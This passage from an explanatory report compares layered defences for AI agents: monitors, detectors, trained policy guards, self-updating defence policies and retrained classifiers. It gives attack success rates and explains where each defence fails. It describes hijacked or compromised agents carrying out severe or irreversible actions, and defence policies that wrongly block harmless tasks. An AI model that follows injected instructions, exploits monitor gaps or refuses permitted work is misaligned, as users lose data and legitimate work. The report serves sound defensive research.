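| Simulated result | Strict monitor | Monitor with marking and detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds in one try | 4% | 0.3% |
| Attack succeeds within 25 tries | 8% | 8% |
| Attack succeeds with a fully compromised model | 23% | 23% |
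| Harmless tasks completed | 98% | 93% |

The detector stopped most of the single attempts that the monitor would have allowed, but it lowered the task completion rate by about 4.5 percentage points. It did not change the worst case, because a fully compromised model follows the attacker's instructions whatever the detector does. The 8% figure did not change either, but that result is less informative because the simulation was built on the assumption that detectors weaken with each try.

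The combination did better against fixed attacks on the two real Qwen2.5 models. It stopped all of them, whereas a few had got past the monitor alone. The larger model completed as many harmless tasks as before, but the smaller model's completion rate fell from 71% to 44%.

Extra layers also helped when the monitor was missing rules, but they didn't fully make up for the missing rules. When each rule was present 80% of the time, adding a reviewer who checked risky actions taken after the agent had read outside text cut the worst-case harm from 1.62 to 0.80 on a ten-point scale. When each rule was present 60% of the time, the reviewer cut harm from 3.21 to 2.17, still far above the 0.69 measured for a complete monitor with no reviewer.

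Saving work can make one layer of defence depend on another. In a version with a weaker monitor, the operator could use taint tracking to decide which actions needed review, and automatically send fewer severe actions to the reviewer. When taint tracking failed, a compromised model carried out a severe action in 7.7% of episodes instead of 1.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore advise against efficiency measures that create this dependence.

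### Using rules to train a guard

A developer can also combine hard rules and classifiers by using the rules to produce training data. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, did this at Amazon's cloud company, AWS. Their process runs as follows:

1. The system fills in a policy template for a particular tool, such as "each transfer must not exceed $500", along with code that can check it.
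2. One model writes requests, some of which invite a violation. An agent that hasn't seen the policy responds with tool calls.
3. The system runs each call in a simulated environment that it can reset, and records the result. A language model labels the call as compliant or not, and the system discards cases that the code can't judge.
4. The guard, a 14-billion-parameter model, trains on equal numbers of compliant and violating calls, including ones it got wrong. The process repeats for ten rounds, and attack strategies that prove useful go into an archive for later rounds.

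When deployed, the guard's only inputs are the request, the proposed call, the policy and the current state of the system, all known before the call runs. Every violation in the test used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a tool allow-list would have caught none of them.

| | Policy in the agent's prompt | Trained guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success per episode, familiar kinds of scenario | 14.8% | 8.2% |
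| Attack success per episode, less familiar scenarios | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Harmless requests rejected, familiar | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Harmless requests rejected, less familiar | 9.2% | 5.9% |

The guard cut attack success by 44% and 40% relative to stating the policy in the prompt. About one attack in 12 still succeeded, even though the attacks were fixed and the policies included spending limits that ordinary code can enforce exactly. Shang and colleagues did not compare the guard with a full set of coded rules, and they accept that a company should use such rules where it has them. The guard is for policies that exist only in writing, or that nobody has had time to turn into code.

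The guard may also transfer poorly to a new workplace. Both test sets used the same policy templates as the training data. On recordings of other multi-agent systems, the guard blocked at least one action in 12 of 18 harmless runs, though the untrained model did so in 11.

### Defences that learn from attacks

An attacker who keeps trying learns from every failure, while most defences stay the same until someone retrains them. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this disadvantage without retraining the agent. After each task, a judge model reads the whole record. If the agent did something harmful, the system writes a short policy describing when the danger arises, what signs to look for and how to respond. It groups related policies under more general ones. Before a new task, it adds up to three relevant policies, plus the general ones above them,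 to the agent's prompt.

The researchers tested this with two attack programs that query the defended model and refine their prompts. Each cell below shows the two programs' success rates on a set of harmful requests.

| Model | No defence | Best of four other defences | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0%, 50.0% | 79.7%, 35.2% | 17.8%, 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.3%, 15.6% | 23.1%, 10.1% | 7.1%, 8.5% |
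| Kimi K3 | 19.4%, 28.1% | 12.2%, 13.9% | 10.4%, 10.5% |

The gain was largest on DeepSeek, the easiest of the three models to attack. On the other two, the best competing defence sometimes came within two percentage points of the combined one. Continued learning helped, but much of the benefit came early. In a separate run on GLM-5.2, attackers succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% when the researchers froze the policies after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when the system kept learning.

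The system learns only from attacks that succeed and that the judge notices. In these experiments the judge was the same model as the agent, so an attack that exploited a shared blind spot would produce no policy. Some policies also blocked harmless work. When a legitimate task involved a step that looked harmful by itself, the judge marked it as harmful, and the resulting policy interfered with similar tasks. Because the policies are text in a prompt, a model can also fail to follow them, which isn't possible with a hard boundary.

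Developers can retrain a classifier soon after they discover an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each attack type, had a language model write many variations, and trained an input classifier on them. This cut the success rate of the same attack types by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Text-matching rules that a model wrote from the same examples worked well on the original types but much less well on the altered ones. The researchers chose the alterations in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who studied it after retraining.

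*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector trained once gets worse as real jailbreaks change. Regular retraining on the detector's own labels kept it up to date because the attacks changed slowly. A sudden new method could defeat this, since the detector would label the new attacks as harmless and retraining on those labels would reinforce the error.

All of these methods depend on a person or system noticing the attack in time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a hypothetical developer that updates its models every 24 hours and corrects any serious rise in risk within a month. A month may be enough if a novice needs several months to do harm with the model's help, but not if a universal jailbreak makes that harm possible within days. In case A, the customer list is gone within seconds, so retraining can protect only offices attacked later.

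### Matching defences to threats

Since the defences fail in different ways, a developer can choose the main one for each threat and use the others as support.

| Threat | Main defence | Why it suits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Hard boundary | The user's request gives a trusted standard | False content in permitted actions |
| Irreversible actions, such as deleting records | Hard boundary | An alarm would come too late | Anything the rules mistakenly allow |
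| Dangerous content, such as weapons instructions | Learned classifier | The text itself is the harm | Disguised or divided requests |
| Harmful intent spread over many requests | Classifier that follows sessions and accounts | The pattern is better evidence than any one request | Work split across unlinked accounts |
| Casual misuse | Safety training | It adds no cost per request, and many people give up after a refusal | Persistent users and retrained open models |

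Some of Le and colleagues' results support treating hijacking and user misuse separately. On simulated coding tasks with DeepSeek, hijacking succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence. Two existing defences cut this to 21% and 28%, but a malicious user still succeeded more than 90% of the time against both.

In the same study, Self-Evolving Defense lowered both rates to about 25% with one method, which is a reason to doubt the division. A single system that covers every threat is simpler to run than several specialised tools and leaves fewer gaps. But a 25% attack success rate is far too high for irreversible actions, so such a system would still need a boundary behind it.

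Another objection is that training now stops most tested hijackings. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in one set of browser tests, and strict boundaries can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate tasks. An office that uses its assistant only to summarise newsletters could reasonably rely on the model's training. The argument is weaker when the assistant can open a customer database, because one successful attack among thousands could expose every customer's data.

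The categories also overlap. An employee who pastes in a stranger's prompt is an honest user carrying out an attacker's request. A defender doesn't know beforehand which kind of attack is coming, and if each threat had only one defence, a single gap in the email rules would leave the customer list unprotected. The table is therefore a better guide to what to build first than to what to leave out.

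The phrase "harmful intent" also overstates what classifiers can detect, because the fraudster's email in case B can be identical to an honest notice. Requiring a second person to approve any change of bank details may prevent more of this fraud than a better classifier would.

Finally, few organisations control every layer of defence. The provider trains the model and runs classifiers on its own servers, while the office sets the permissions, and neither can fully test the other's part. The provider can also change its part without the office noticing. In Yang's experiment, a different model from the one requested handled 50 of the 112 batches sent to one judge, and in 36 of those the only sign of the switch was a field in the log. An office that has tested a combination of defences therefore needs to record which model answers each call and test again when the model changes.
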